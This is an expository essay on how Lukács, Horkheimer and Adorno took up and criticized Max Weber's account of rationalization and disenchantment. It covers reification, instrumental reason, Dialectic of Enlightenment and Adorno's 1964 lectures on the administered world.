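# Adorno and Max Weber on rationalization and the disenchantment of the world

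## Weber's account of rationalization and how Lukács changed it

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German economist and one of the founders of sociology, held that calculation, rules and method were shaping more and more of Western life, a process he called rationalization. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács (1885–1971), who had belonged to Weber's circle in Heidelberg before becoming a Communist, combined Weber's account with Karl Marx's analysis of capitalism in a 1923 book. Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) and Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969), philosophers of the Frankfurt School, drew heavily on both men for their critique of reason as an instrument of domination.

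### Rationalization and disenchantment

Weber applied the word "rationalization" to religion, law and music as much as to business, so no single definition covers all his uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber*, the cases share an increase in knowledge, impersonality and control.

Acting rationally requires knowledge of cause and effect, because it means acting on a view of the probable consequences. Modern science has developed this knowledge furthest, and has pushed religion and metaphysics out of the explanation of events. Impersonality is easiest to see in a firm's account book, which records workers as numbers, whatever their family or standing in the village. Modern courts and offices are impersonal in the same way. A judge applies a general code "without anger or passion", whereas an older kind of judge settled each dispute according to the particular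 case and the people in it. Control includes both mastering nature through technology and disciplining people in the factory and the office. Weber traced part of that discipline to the Puritans, who treated work as a calling and methodically supervised their own conduct. They were looking for signs of salvation, and did not intend the disciplined workforce that resulted.

Disenchantment (*Entzauberung*, literally the removal of magic) is the change in belief that occurs during rationalization. Weber (1919) explained it with a streetcar in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich. Unless he is a physicist, the passenger has no idea how the car moves, but he can count on its moving, and that is enough for him. A hunter in an earlier society knew far more about his own tools. Weber bet that even the economists in the hall would disagree about why money buys sometimes more and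 sometimes less. So modern people do not individually know more about the conditions they live under. But they no longer need to plead with spirits, because they are convinced that they could find out about those conditions if they wanted to, that no mysterious powers are at work, and that "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation".

People in a disenchanted world therefore need not understand it, and most of them take its calculability on trust. They also cannot learn from calculation what any of it is for, and here Weber turned to the novelist Leo Tolstoy. Abraham, or a peasant of the past, could die "satiated with life" because life had given him what it had to offer. Someone who lives amid endless progress can grow tired of life but never satiated with it, since there is always a further step to come. Death therefore loses its meaning and, on Tolstoy's view, so does civilized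 life. Weber did not simply endorse this view, but he agreed with Tolstoy that the question of how people should live cannot be answered by science.

### Kinds of action and kinds of order

In his unfinished treatise *Economy and Society*, Weber draws two distinctions that later writers often merge. He distinguishes means-end from value rationality to classify actions, and formal from substantive rationality to describe an economy, a legal system or an administration.

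A person acts with means-end rationality (*Zweckrationalität*) when she weighs means, ends and side effects against one another, based on how she expects things and other people to behave. She acts with value rationality (*Wertrationalität*) when she does something because she considers it binding in itself, regardless of the consequences. Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the 1947 English translation of the treatise's first part, explained the difference in terms of sacrifice. In value-rational action a person pursues one absolute value without considering what she must sacrifice for it, while in means-end action she has several values and stops serving one of them when it would require too large a sacrifice of the rest.

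A pacifist who refuses military service because he believes killing is wrong, and who would refuse even if it changed nothing, acts value-rationally. Another pacifist, who asks whether prison, exile or a seat in parliament would do most to shorten the war, and how much his family would suffer, acts means-end rationally. Weber counted both as rational, but added that the more absolute a value becomes for someone, the more irrational the conduct is by means-end standards, because the person gives less weight to consequences. Means-end rationality includes judging how much of one end to give up for another, so it is broader than what Horkheimer and Adorno later attacked as instrumental reason, which is reason reduced to finding means for ends that are left unexamined.

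Formal rationality is the degree to which an economy, legal system or administration runs on exact calculation or general rules. Substantive rationality is the degree to which the outcome satisfies some stated value, such as meeting everyone's needs. An invented example shows how the two can come apart. A bakery turns out 1,000 loaves a day at a cost of 1.00 mark each, and delivery to either of two towns adds 0.10. The richer town pays 2.00 a loaf and will take the whole output. The poorer town, where the mill has closed, can pay only 1.20, and it needs 400 loaves to keep its people from going hungry. The bookkeeper compares two plans:

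| Plan | Profit from the richer town | Profit from the poorer town | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 loaves to the richer town | 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 | 0 | 900 marks |
| 600 to the richer town, 400 to the poorer | 600 × 0.90 = 540 | 400 × 0.10 = 40 | 580 marks |

The bakery would make a small profit on every loaf sold in the poorer town, but it would earn 320 marks a day less than by selling in the richer one, so all the bread goes to the richer town. The decision is highly formally rational because every item is measured in money and the comparison is exact. It is substantively irrational by the standard of need, but would be judged differently by another standard, such as the owner's right to sell to whomever he likes. Weber's concept of substantive rationality therefore requires that the standard be named.

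Weber did not regard such cases as accidents. Parsons lists the conditions that Weber thought exact calculation depends on. Independent firms must compete, because only competition yields prices fit for accounting. Capital accounting also needs free markets, secure ownership and workplace discipline. And production must follow effective demand, meaning demand backed by money, rather than need as such. Conversely, if the government orders the bakery to supply the poorer town at a fixed price, more people eat, but the bakery's accounts become a worse guide to what things cost.

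Weber's distinction between means-end and value rationality does not match his distinction between formal and substantive rationality. A mayor who wants to feed the poorer town, and who compares the costs of a subsidy, a soup kitchen and a municipal oven, uses means-end rationality to serve a substantive standard. A judge may apply a formal code out of a value-rational devotion to the law and never ask what the rulings lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless puts the German word for means-end rationality beside "formal" and the word for value rationality beside "substantive", as if the paired terms were equivalent. Stephen Kalberg, in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, complains that commentators have generally treated the concept too narrowly. He finds four types in Weber (practical, theoretical, substantive and formal) and argues that only ethical substantive rationality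 introduces methodical ways of life. If he is right, rationalization cannot just be the growth of means-end calculation in place of values, since the Puritans' methodical conduct, which did much to start modern capitalism, came from an ethic.

### The iron cage and the conflict of values

Weber expected rationalization to end in two conditions that look like opposites. One is the "iron cage", an image from near the close of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). Predictable laws and markets help people carry out their own plans, but the same order also reduces them to cogs. It persists after the religious conviction that helped build it has gone, so people now have to work in a calling, as the Puritans had wanted to. Weber left open who would live in the cage (the German word, *Gehäuse*, means a casing or shell). He could imagine new prophets, a rebirth of old ideals,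 or "mechanized petrification", with specialists without spirit and pleasure-seekers without heart.

The other condition is a conflict of values that nobody can settle. Religion once ranked the goods of life for everyone. When it loses that authority, holiness, beauty, goodness and truth become separate values that can conflict. Weber cited Baudelaire's *Fleurs du mal* as showing that something can be beautiful in the very respect in which it is not good. He compared the situation to ancient polytheism, and in the lecture he described the old gods rising from their graves as impersonal forces and resuming their struggle. In his example, someone who turns the other cheek, as the Sermon on the Mount demands, gives up the dignity of resisting evil and shares responsibility for letting it win. Science cannot show whether that person chose rightly. Medicine likewise presupposes that life is worth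 preserving and cannot prove it.

Weber thought reason could help people examine their ends. He told the students that a teacher can show someone which means an end requires and which side effects will follow. A teacher can also work out which ultimate position a practical stand follows from and which positions it contradicts. Weber called this service clarity, and it can lead a person to give an account of what her own conduct ultimately means. But he thought argument could not settle the choice between two consistent positions, so the person has to decide between them.

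Weber attached two reservations to this account, which people tend to forget when they remember only the iron cage. First, he denied that there is a universal law of history. Parsons stresses that Weber saw the great Asian civilizations as different lines of development, not as arrested stages on the way to the modern West, and that he attributed the Western order to a particular combination of circumstances. Second, Weber held that each field of life can be rationalized toward very different ends, so what is rational from one point of view may be irrational from another. Unceasing work, for example, makes sense as a test of grace but very little sense as a route to happiness. On this view, anyone who says that the world as a whole is becoming more rational must specify in which respect and for whom.

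### Lukács: the commodity behind the calculation

Weber had mentioned the young Lukács in passing in the Munich lecture, as a philosopher of art. By the time *History and Class Consciousness* appeared in 1923, Lukács had served in the short-lived Hungarian soviet government of 1919 and seen it fall. Workers had not risen in support of the revolutionary regimes in Germany and Hungary, and Westerman's *The Reification of Consciousness* describes Lukács's book as an exploration of that refusal. Lukács looked for the answer in people's consciousness, while other Marxists went on calculating the necessary collapse of capitalism. Weber was useful to him because he had described in detail how a capitalist order trains people to think and behave.

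Lukács, though, started from Marx's idea of the fetishism of commodities. Marx meant that when people produce for exchange, the social relation between their labors appears to them as a relation between the products. In the bakery example, the prices of 2.00 and 1.20 express a relation between owners, bakers and a town without wages, but they look like facts about bread. Marx thought that in its purest form the illusion makes it seem as natural for money to bear interest as for pear trees to bear pears. Lukács generalized this idea into reification. Stedman Jones, in *The Marxism of the Early Lukács*, draws from the book a definition of reification as the process through which relations between people take on the appearance of relations between things. In the book's central essay, *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*, Lukács (1923) treats reification as more than a mistake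 in perception, because workers really do sell their capacity to work as if it were an object they owned, and really do have to obey the movements of the market.

Trade alone does not produce this condition. Marx had observed that exchange began at the borders between communities, where it left most of life unchanged. Lukács insisted that a society with occasional trade differs in kind from one that satisfies all its needs through the market. Only the market society has a class of workers who are free to sell their labor and have nothing else to sell, and he argued that only such a society requires calculability to "embrace every aspect of life".

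Lukács began with the factory. Managers break the job down into simple operations and fix the time for each, so that what used to be a rough average, known from experience, becomes a fixed quota. Taylorism, the "scientific management" of the period, extends the analysis to the worker's psychology. His personal qualities now count mainly as sources of error. The process he tends would run the same way with anyone else in his place. Lukács called the worker's attitude contemplative because he watches a system of laws at work and adapts himself to it. Andrew Feenberg, in *The Meta-Theory of Philosophy*, takes this to be the model for every other form of reification in Lukács's book. The entrepreneur is also contemplative in this sense, since he forecasts what the market will do and positions himself to profit by it.

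Lukács quoted Weber at length on law and the state. In one passage Weber wrote that the modern state is, sociologically, a business concern just as a factory is. The artisan, the knight and the landowning peasant had owned their tools or weapons, which gave them some independence, whereas the factory hand, the civil servant, the soldier and the university assistant all depend on whoever controls the equipment. In the other passage Weber explained why capitalism needs such a state. Firms with expensive fixed plant have to be able to predict what courts and officials will do, so they need a judge who works more or less like a vending machine, with the files and the fees going in at the top and the judgment coming out at the bottom. Lukács called the analysis very pertinent and disputed none of it, but where Weber had treated factory, army and office as cases of one kind of organization, Lukács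 used the analysis to argue that the office reproduces the factory. In the office, he argued, the specialist sells a single mental faculty, detached from the rest of the person, and the official's pride in his impartial conscientiousness shows that the division of labor has now entered "the realm of ethics". He considered journalists, who sell their temperament and powers of expression, the most grotesque case.

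### Rational parts, irrational whole

Lukács had so far attributed the process Weber described to a new cause, but his next step owes less to Weber. He argued that rationalization is limited by its own formalism. Each firm, branch of law and science perfects its own system of rules by disregarding the concrete content it deals with, so the systems fit together only by chance. Nobody notices this in ordinary times, but in an economic crisis the connections break, and goods that had counted only as prices suddenly matter as things people need and cannot get.

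Lukács argued that this must be so. Competing owners can calculate only if the details of production follow known laws and the market is at least predictable in terms of probability. But if society as a whole ran on a plan that everyone could know, owners would have nothing left to compete over. Complete knowledge of the whole would give its possessor a monopoly, which would amount to "the virtual abolition of the capitalist economy". Exact calculation in the parts therefore depends on the whole remaining unplanned and not fully known. Weber's tension between formal and substantive rationality is a similar idea, but Weber judged the outcome by an outside value, such as need, while Lukács claimed that the system fails by its own standard of rational order.

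Lukács then extended the argument to economics, law and philosophy. He argued that economics builds exact laws of exchange but leaves out the usefulness of goods, so economists see only chaos in a crisis, when usefulness becomes decisive. Jurists once hoped to derive the content of law from reason. Later they settled for a formal calculus of legal consequences and left the origin of laws to history and sociology. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen could then call the enactment of law a "great mystery". Philosophy might have connected the special sciences, but it accepts their results as given and examines only the conditions of their validity. Feenberg sees this as the first challenge within Marxism to enlightenment itself, rather than to its limits or abuse, and to that extent as an anticipation of Horkheimer and Adorno.

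In *The Standpoint of the Proletariat*, the third part of the essay, Lukács included Weber in this criticism. Weber's method relies on ideal types, which are deliberately one-sided models. Lukács argued that a formal typology can use historical facts only as illustrations and has no more than a chance connection with the course of history. He granted that Weber, unlike the sociologists who looked for historical laws, knew this and built the limitation into his method from the start, but he thought that recognizing the limitation did not overcome it. Lukács's criticism assumes that someone can know history as a whole, which Weber denied, so it will persuade only readers who already think such knowledge is possible.

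### The working class as the way out

Lukács assigned that knowledge to the working class. Workers and owners live in the same reified world, and he admitted that taking up the workers' standpoint at first changes "nothing at all". But their interests affect what each class can recognize about that world. Lukács built on Marx's claim that the owning class feels confirmed in its alienation, while the workers feel destroyed by it. He argued that the worker is the commodity on which the system depends, so when workers understand their own position they understand capitalist society, and when they act on that understanding they change that society. He called the class the identical subject-object of history because it is both the one who knows and acts and the object of that knowledge and action. What had appeared to be things would then dissolve into the processes between people that Lukács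 said they had been all along.

The weakest step in Lukács's argument is the one from workers' suffering to their insight. Workers who feel destroyed by their condition will not necessarily grasp its causes, and by Lukács's own account reification has shaped their minds as deeply as anyone's. The events that prompted the book also count against his prediction. Lukács could answer that he was describing what the position of the class makes possible, not what most workers believe, but then his theory no longer gives a way to tell when, or whether, the possibility will become real. Adorno kept the concept of reification but later raised his own objections.

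Lukács kept nearly all of Weber's description of modern society, including the calculable factory, the machine-like judge, the specialist without spirit, and the separation of people from the tools they use. He replaced Weber's explanation and the expectations that went with it. In Weber's history, law, bookkeeping, technology and a religious ethic all contributed to rationalization, and disenchantment had been under way for thousands of years. Lukács traced the modern condition to one source, the dominance of the commodity in society, and so dated it to modern capitalism. Weber saw in the gulf between facts and values a permanent struggle that each person has to face, but Lukács thought that reification had produced the gulf and that a different society could close it.

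Weber and Lukács both held that firms can calculate exactly only if they compete and no one fully controls the economy as a whole. Weber inferred that a fully rational planned economy is impossible, because prices assigned by an office are too arbitrary to calculate with. Lukács concluded instead that capitalism must be abolished, but he never explained in the essay how the economy that replaced it would make these calculations.

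## Disenchantment and instrumental reason in Dialectic of Enlightenment

Lukács wrote when he could still hope that the working class would bring down capitalism. Two decades later, in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) had to explain fascism, and they asked why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism "instead of entering a truly human state". They wrote the book in exile in Los Angeles, dictating long stretches of it together. Their Institute of Social Research issued a mimeographed typescript in 1944, and Querido published the book in Amsterdam in 1947, after Horkheimer and Adorno had replaced many of its Marxist terms.

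Horkheimer and Adorno write in the first few lines of the opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, that "Enlightenment's program was the disenchantment of the world". The phrase is Weber's, but they do not name him there. An editor's note in the 2002 English translation gives the source as *Science as a Vocation*. In their own notes, Horkheimer and Adorno cite Weber once, for his economic history, on a point about barter in antiquity.

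Horkheimer and Adorno used "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, not just the eighteenth-century movement, and they held that it had always aimed to free people from fear and make them masters. They changed Weber's idea by calling disenchantment a program, which implies a purpose, whereas Weber had described a shift in belief that nobody planned. They found the purpose in Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted knowledge to yield effective procedures and compared knowledge sought only for satisfaction to a courtesan, good for pleasure but not for offspring. Bacon's examples of useful inventions were printing, artillery and the compass. Horkheimer and Adorno updated the list with the radio, the dive bomber and remote control, and added that people study nature in order to dominate both nature and one another.

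### From fear to calculation

Horkheimer and Adorno begin their history of reason with terror. Early people faced a nature far stronger than themselves, and their cry at something unfamiliar became its name. Ethnologists call the diffuse power behind such names mana. Someone who treats a tree as the seat of mana sees it as both a tree and something more. They trace later distinctions between appearance and essence, or between an effect and the force behind it, to this double view. In their view, explanation therefore grows out of fear and is still driven by it, since people feel safe only when nothing unknown remains.

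Magic was an early way of coping in which a shaman imitated the demon he wanted to frighten or appease, changing masks as the spirits changed. This is mimesis, which means knowing or coping with something by becoming like it. Magic pursued ends, as science does, but the shaman addressed a particular wind, or the demon in a particular sick person, rather than a specimen of a kind. Horkheimer and Adorno called magic "bloody untruth", but they thought that people who gave it up also lost a way of knowing things without first classifying them.

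Sacrifice introduced the substitution of one creature for another, which *The Concept of Enlightenment* treats as a step toward discursive logic. In Greek legend a hind dies in place of a king's daughter, and in the Bible a lamb dies in place of the firstborn. But the chosen animal is sacred, and no other can take its place at that moment. Laboratory experiments remove this restriction, because a rabbit is used as a sample of its kind and another rabbit would serve as well. The market similarly makes unlike things comparable by reducing them to quantities.

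The chapter on Odysseus also treats sacrifice as a kind of trade. Worshippers who offered a god so many oxen for his goodwill were bargaining with him. They were also cheating him, since a god whom people can manage with gifts has already lost some of his power. Lukács had traced calculation to the commodity, and Horkheimer and Adorno traced the commodity back to sacrifice, because they regarded exchange as secularized sacrifice.

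Myths explained where things came from, and people turned them into doctrine by recording and collecting them. A hierarchy of gods in heaven replaced local spirits. Zeus now governed the sky instead of being identical with it, much as a landowner like Odysseus governed his distant herdsmen. The preface summarizes this as the thesis "Myth is already enlightenment". The tellers of myths were already ordering a frightening world so that they could survey it, and their critics attacked them with the same demand for explanation. Philosophers turned that demand on the gods, then on Plato's Forms, and eventually on substance and cause, each time finding that the older conviction was only a belief. Thinkers came to trust only what they could calculate and use, and they regarded even human rights as mere belief, like the old metaphysical ideas.

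The companion thesis, that enlightenment reverts to mythology, depends on a comparison between scientific law and fate. For the Greeks, the death of the plants each autumn repeated a single ancient event, the abduction of Persephone. A scientist who explains an event by a law also treats it as a repetition. Even the unknown in an equation is made familiar, as x, before anyone has solved for it. *The Concept of Enlightenment* adds that thought, once it has become an automatic process, imitates the machine it produced, until the machine can replace it. People who think this way judge what is possible by what exists. They do the same with their own society, and so accept as necessary a development that makes them more powerless each time their standard of living rises.

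Comparing laws of nature to fate is weak as an account of physics. A law of nature states what happens under given conditions, and someone who knows the conditions can often change them to avoid the result, whereas nobody can escape fate this way. The comparison works better for society, where people mistake for fate something that they produce themselves and could change together, as Lukács had argued about the market. Horkheimer and Adorno blamed "a social context which induces blindness" and not technology as such, though their sweeping sentences about science make this easy to miss.

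### Odysseus and the Sirens

Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate their argument with an episode from Book XII of the *Odyssey*. The Sirens know everything that happened at Troy, and no one who hears them sing can resist. Horkheimer and Adorno interpret the temptation as losing oneself in the past and letting go of the self that plans ahead. The sorceress Circe has warned Odysseus, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to row as hard as they can. He has himself tied to the mast and listens. When he signals to the men to untie him, they leave him bound.

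Odysseus gets past the Sirens through a loophole. They have a claim on every sailor who hears them, but the ancient terms do not specify whether he must be free to move, so Odysseus listens while tied to the mast. He keeps control of the ship, the crew and himself, but he cannot act on what he hears. The song becomes something to contemplate, like music at a concert, and his pleas for release have no more effect than applause. He also gives up work. Following Hegel's account of lord and servant, Horkheimer and Adorno argued that a master who deals with things only through other people loses his grasp of them.

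The rowers do handle things, but under compulsion and without enjoyment. They cannot hear the Sirens' song, their commander or one another, and they know only that the song is dangerous. By leaving Odysseus tied up, they save his life and their own, but they also keep the arrangement going. Horkheimer and Adorno compared the rowers to factory workers, a comparison not found in Homer, where they are comrades in arms who take shares of the plunder. Horkheimer and Adorno called the scene an allegory, which can make a mechanism clear without showing that it operated in archaic Greece.

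In Dialectic of Enlightenment, a means of survival becomes an end in itself. A person who wants to survive in a dangerous world learns to hold down her impulses. This self-control serves her life at first, but the impulses she suppresses belong to the living being she was trying to keep alive. This is why the book claims that "self-preservation destroys the very thing which is to be preserved". Once people stop recognizing themselves as natural creatures with wants of their own, they can no longer say what social progress or greater productive power is for, yet they go on pursuing both. Horkheimer and Adorno described the history of civilization as the turning inward of sacrifice, in which people who once killed a victim for the gods now give up part of themselves.

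In Weber's account of the Puritans, work outlived its purpose when a particular faith faded. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* places this loss of purpose much earlier, when human beings first acquire a self. That seems too strong as a claim about self-control in general, since someone who postpones a pleasure to have a greater one later still has a purpose. Horkheimer and Adorno's best reply is that in existing society those who renounce give up more of their lives than they get back. But the loss then comes from an unjust exchange as well as from renunciation, and a different society might avoid it. They allowed for this when they wrote that Odysseus's self-denial also points toward a society that no longer needs renunciation.

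### Kant, Sade and the choice of ends

A later chapter argues that reason, at least in the form that modern science and business recognize, cannot tell people what their self-control is for. Immanuel Kant had described enlightened people as those who use their understanding without direction from anyone else. Horkheimer and Adorno compare him with the Marquis de Sade, whose heroine Juliette does the same. She rejects God and the Ten Commandments for lack of proof, and she commits her crimes methodically. She advises a criminal to think the plan over for several days, weigh every consequence and get rid of remorse. Kant, too, wanted reason to master the feelings, and he counted a kind of apathy among the conditions of virtue.

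In the chapter, reason means arranging knowledge into a consistent system. A plan for a massacre can be as consistent as a plan for a hospital. If someone claims that one of these goals is rational in itself, an enlightened critic will ask for proof and, finding none, dismiss the claim as superstition. Reason is therefore "neutral with regard to ends". Horkheimer and Adorno credited Sade and Friedrich Nietzsche with openly admitting that reason provides no fundamental argument against murder. They meant that formal reason is no closer to morality than to immorality, not that it supports murder.

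Kant thought he had such an argument. His moral law requires each person to act only on principles that could hold for everyone, and he held that reason itself lays down this law. Horkheimer and Adorno replied that Kant never derived the law and finally had to call it a "fact of reason", which is no help where that fact is missing. By enlightened standards, they wrote, a citizen who gave up a profit out of pure respect for the law would be a fool. A Kantian can answer that they are judging practical reason by the standard of natural science, which Kant refused to do. The chapter makes a good case about calculating reason but does not show that people have no other kind. Horkheimer and Adorno even found another kind in Kant's idea of human beings living together freely.

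Weber had come close to the same conclusion when he denied that science can choose between values, but he thought people remained committed to their rival values. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* argues that critics who demand proof of every loyalty end up destroying them all, and that those in power can then decree whatever loyalties suit them. This helps explain how fascism could combine efficient organization with invented myths.

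If reason favors no end, it does not favor power or self-preservation either, so Horkheimer and Adorno needed a further argument to single out self-preservation. They argued that it seems the most plausible guide once all feelings count as equal, and that the free market then left it unrestrained. This is a reasonable claim about people who have to compete for a living, but it is a claim about a society and does not follow from the formal character of reason.

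Horkheimer (1947) put the problem more simply in *Eclipse of Reason*, which grew out of lectures he gave at Columbia University early in 1944. Subjective reason fits means to ends that an individual already has. Objective reason, which Plato and the German idealists sought, is an order in reality itself from which people could learn what to aim at. Horkheimer argued that as subjective reason displaced objective reason, it lost even its own power to discover anything new. He compared it to a razor blade sharpened too often. The 1967 German edition had "instrumental reason" in its title, and readers now use that phrase for what both books criticize.

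In a footnote Horkheimer compared his distinction between subjective and objective reason with the one between functional and substantial rationality in Weber's school. He valued what Weber and his followers had written about bureaucracy. But he thought Weber had sided so firmly with subjective reason that he allowed no rational way of telling a better end from a worse one, and had thereby helped philosophy to give up defining human goals. This criticism is fair about the final choice between values, but it overlooks the help Weber thought reason could give before that choice. Horkheimer also criticized the Catholic philosophers who were trying to revive the medieval version of objective reason, and he offered no new derivation of ends himself.

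### A history that begins with Homer

Weber's account and the one in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* differ on five points:

| | Weber | *Dialectic of Enlightenment* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time span | Disenchantment goes back to antiquity; the modern order is recent | One development from magic through Homer to fascism |
| Driving cause | Several, among them law, bookkeeping, technology and a religious ethic | Fear of nature and self-preservation, which continue in the rule of some people over others |
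| Specific to the West? | Yes, as a particular combination of circumstances | Supposedly the course of European civilization, though its causes operate everywhere |
| Domination of nature | One form of control among several | The root of control over other people and over oneself |
| Can reason correct itself? | It can clarify ends but cannot settle the choice between them | Yes, if thought recognizes its own part in domination |

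The time spans of the two accounts are closer than they look. Weber traced disenchantment back to the Hebrew prophets, and Horkheimer and Adorno also wrote of the disenchanted world of Judaism. They differed from him more sharply over causes. Weber studied China and India to find out why modern capitalism had arisen in the West. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* mentions Vedic hymns and shamans as further instances of a single process, but a process that operates everywhere cannot explain why capitalism arose in the West in particular.

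Horkheimer and Adorno were more hopeful than Weber that reason could correct itself. In the preface, they wrote that they had no doubt that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, though they admitted that they were assuming this. They thought that the mind could recognize itself as a piece of nature struggling to survive and give up its claim to mastery, which they called the "remembrance of nature within the subject". They also observed that language and machines work for anyone who learns to use them, so rulers cannot keep them entirely to themselves. But it is difficult to explain how thought can criticize domination if it has served domination from the start, a problem Jürgen Habermas later pressed. Horkheimer and Adorno promised that their critique would prepare a positive concept of enlightenment, and in 1946 they discussed another book on the subject, but they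 never wrote it.

Capitalism raises a further problem for a history that begins with Homer. Horkheimer and Adorno described Odysseus as *homo oeconomicus*, the calculating individual of economic theory, and as a forerunner of Robinson Crusoe. They cite Weber only once, in this passage, for the point that ancient households produced most of what they consumed and exchanged surpluses only occasionally. This counts against them, because for Lukács it made ancient society different in kind from a capitalist one. Weber called traders like Odysseus adventurer capitalists. He found them in every age and distinguished them from the modern firm, with its free wage labor and capital accounts. That firm may depend on cunning and self-denial, but these existed for more than two thousand years before it did, so they are not enough to explain why it appeared.

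*Dialectic of Enlightenment* argues that earlier enlightenments replaced one set of gods with another, whereas the modern one spares no belief, not even those the bourgeois order needs to survive. Weber could have accepted much of this. But it describes a change in what people believe, and does not explain how a class of workers came to have nothing to sell but their labor. The book relies for that explanation on Marx's account of capitalism, which it uses throughout but does not set out.

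## Adorno's criticism of Weber in the 1960s

*Dialectic of Enlightenment* took over Weber's phrase about disenchantment without naming him. Adorno discussed him openly in 1964, the centenary of Weber's birth, when German sociologists devoted their congress in Heidelberg (28–30 April) to his work. Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher who had worked with Horkheimer's institute in exile and was then teaching at Brandeis University, gave a lecture at the congress on industrialism and capitalism that several panel members sharply criticized.

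Marcuse argued that formal rationality conceals domination. Vasconcellos (2018) quotes his reasoning at length in *Marcuse crítico de Weber*. Formal rationality concerns only whether the process of production can be calculated, not what is produced or for whom. But in Weber's account the calculation starts from two historical facts that it cannot justify. People get what they need only insofar as private firms expect to profit from supplying it, and workers depend for their existence on firms that expect to profit from hiring them. An efficient apparatus is always a means to an end outside it, and here that end is profit. Marcuse granted that modern production might have to separate workers from the means of production, but he denied that it had to make servants of them. He thought that automation could free them from much of their work.

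Weber did not really conceal any of this, since he had listed workplace discipline and production for paying customers among the conditions of exact calculation. Marcuse had a stronger objection, that Weber's concepts make a historical arrangement look inevitable. Adorno shared this objection, and at the congress he praised a paper by Ursula Jaerisch for its criticism that Weber had turned rationalization into an inescapable destiny.

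Two weeks later Adorno began a lecture course in Frankfurt, published in English as *Philosophical Elements of a Theory of Society* (2019). He told the students that the reactions to Marcuse had shown how much established sociologists hated theory, and he promised to return to Weber repeatedly because of the centenary.

### Why Weber began with rational action

In the first lecture, on 12 May, Adorno counted Weber partly among the positivists, meaning people who treat concepts as mere tools for ordering facts. Weber's ideal types fit this description, since a researcher compares them with real cases and can then discard them. But Adorno thought Weber's historical studies contained far more theory than his statements about method allowed, and he advised the students to concentrate on what Weber did. Weber had described a single tendency running through the whole of society, and nobody can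 observe such a tendency as a fact.

Adorno also found two reversals in Weber's material. In the first, people obey a charismatic leader because they believe he has exceptional gifts, as Muhammad's followers did in Arabia. Over time the position becomes hereditary, and the rule becomes traditional and may even acquire a bureaucracy. In the second, rational administration is meant to be transparent and compatible with democracy, but officials entrench themselves and their rule becomes opaque and irrational. Adorno was impressed by how precisely Weber, who died in 1920, had predicted this for the Bolsheviks.

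Adorno called these reversals dialectical because each form of rule turns into its opposite through its own development, whereas an ideal type is supposed to have no movement of its own. Weber could have accepted both reversals without calling them dialectical. In *Economy and Society* he says that charismatic rule must change its character to last, and that it may become traditional, legal or a mixture of the two. This is a generalization about what lasting rule requires, and it leaves the outcome more open than Adorno's summary does.

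Lichtblau (2012), in *Theodor W. Adornos ›Theorie der Gesellschaft‹*, argues that Adorno was wrong to call Weber a positivist. Weber wanted a "science of reality", which later readers mistook for a call for research based on mass statistics. Lichtblau also complains that Adorno and Habermas used Weber as a whipping boy while relying on him to fill gaps in their own theories. He nevertheless endorses Adorno's advice to use Weber's historical sociology independently of Weber's writings on method, advice that holds even if Weber was not a positivist.

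On 7 July Adorno explained why rationality had become Weber's key category. Weber wanted to understand social action from within, whereas the French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1858–1917) had insisted that society confronts people as an external constraint and that sociologists should study it like a thing. Adorno thought that rational action connected the two positions. If someone turns down a job offer, a friend who knows the circumstances can reconstruct the reasons, and the person will usually have already considered any advice the friend gives, and more thoroughly. They reach the same considerations because they face the same conditions, which neither of them chose. People who act rationally in this sense keep their impulses and their conscience from taking over, to the extent that their situation demands it. So when Weber understands an action from within, he is largely understanding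 how someone has adapted to the pressure that Durkheim described.

Adorno's argument works well for means-end rationality but does not cover value rationality. Others can fully understand a pacifist who refuses military service on principle, even though he has not adapted to anything. Adorno left such cases out by treating conscience as something that rational people hold in check.

### The administered world

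Adorno's main criticism of Weber is an immanent critique, in which he held society to its own standard of rationality and tried to show that it fails. In the last lecture, on 28 July, Adorno said he was using "rationality" very much in Weber's sense, in which an organization is rational if its means offer the best chance of reaching its goals. Modern companies, ministries and armies often do well by this test, but each sets its goals separately, and the goals conflict. Nobody sets a goal for the whole, so the purpose of people's living together is left to a "blind interplay of forces". The whole is therefore irrational even though its parts are rational, as Lukács had already argued about capitalism. Adorno added that the rationality of the parts may make matters worse, because the better each sector organizes itself, the more effectively it can pursue its own interest against the others.

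Adorno called this condition the administered world. The lecture of 23 July, which survives only in a student's notes, gives an everyday example. Someone enters an office as the object of an official's procedure, and the official first makes him wait. The planning may be rational from above, but the person it concerns has no say in it. The notes credit the sociologist Karl Mannheim, not Lukács, with first recognizing the split between rational sectors and an irrational whole.

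On 2 July Adorno had warned against picturing the rational and irrational parts of society as lying side by side. He thought the system's rationality produced what looked like departures from it. His example was farming, where many farms survived only by exploiting the women and children of the family while technology advanced rapidly elsewhere. Adorno thought that calculation for profit either created or sustained such backward areas, so they were not simply leftovers that rationalization had yet to reach. Marx had similarly argued that market exchange produces inequality even though equal is traded for equal and everyone follows the rules.

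Weber might have replied that his test applies to someone who has an end, and that society as a whole has none and so cannot fail it. Adorno needs society as a whole to have some purpose, such as meeting people's needs, but this looks like what Weber called a substantive standard, brought in from outside. Lichtblau's account of Adorno's method suggests an answer. Adorno, like Marx, took his standard from liberal capitalism's own promise of free and equal exchange. Lichtblau sees a difficulty, because Adorno also believed that monopolies and state intervention had largely replaced the liberal economy. If so, it is unclear why anyone should still judge the present order by that promise.

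Armaments are a better example, because they can be judged by their own purpose, security, rather than by an outside standard. Adorno argued that military spending in both East and West consumed enormous amounts of national income and diverted it from needs that existing technology could have met. He thought that unplanned production created imbalances which arms orders helped to absorb, so that society continued to exist "only because it is ready to blow itself up at any moment". The engineers and planners may do their work efficiently, and an arms race can follow from rational decisions by both sides. If each government believes that it is safer with more weapons, whatever its rival does, both will keep buying them, and both may end up poorer and in greater danger. Adorno did not set out this reasoning, but it shows how organizations that exist to provide security can defeat their own purpose.

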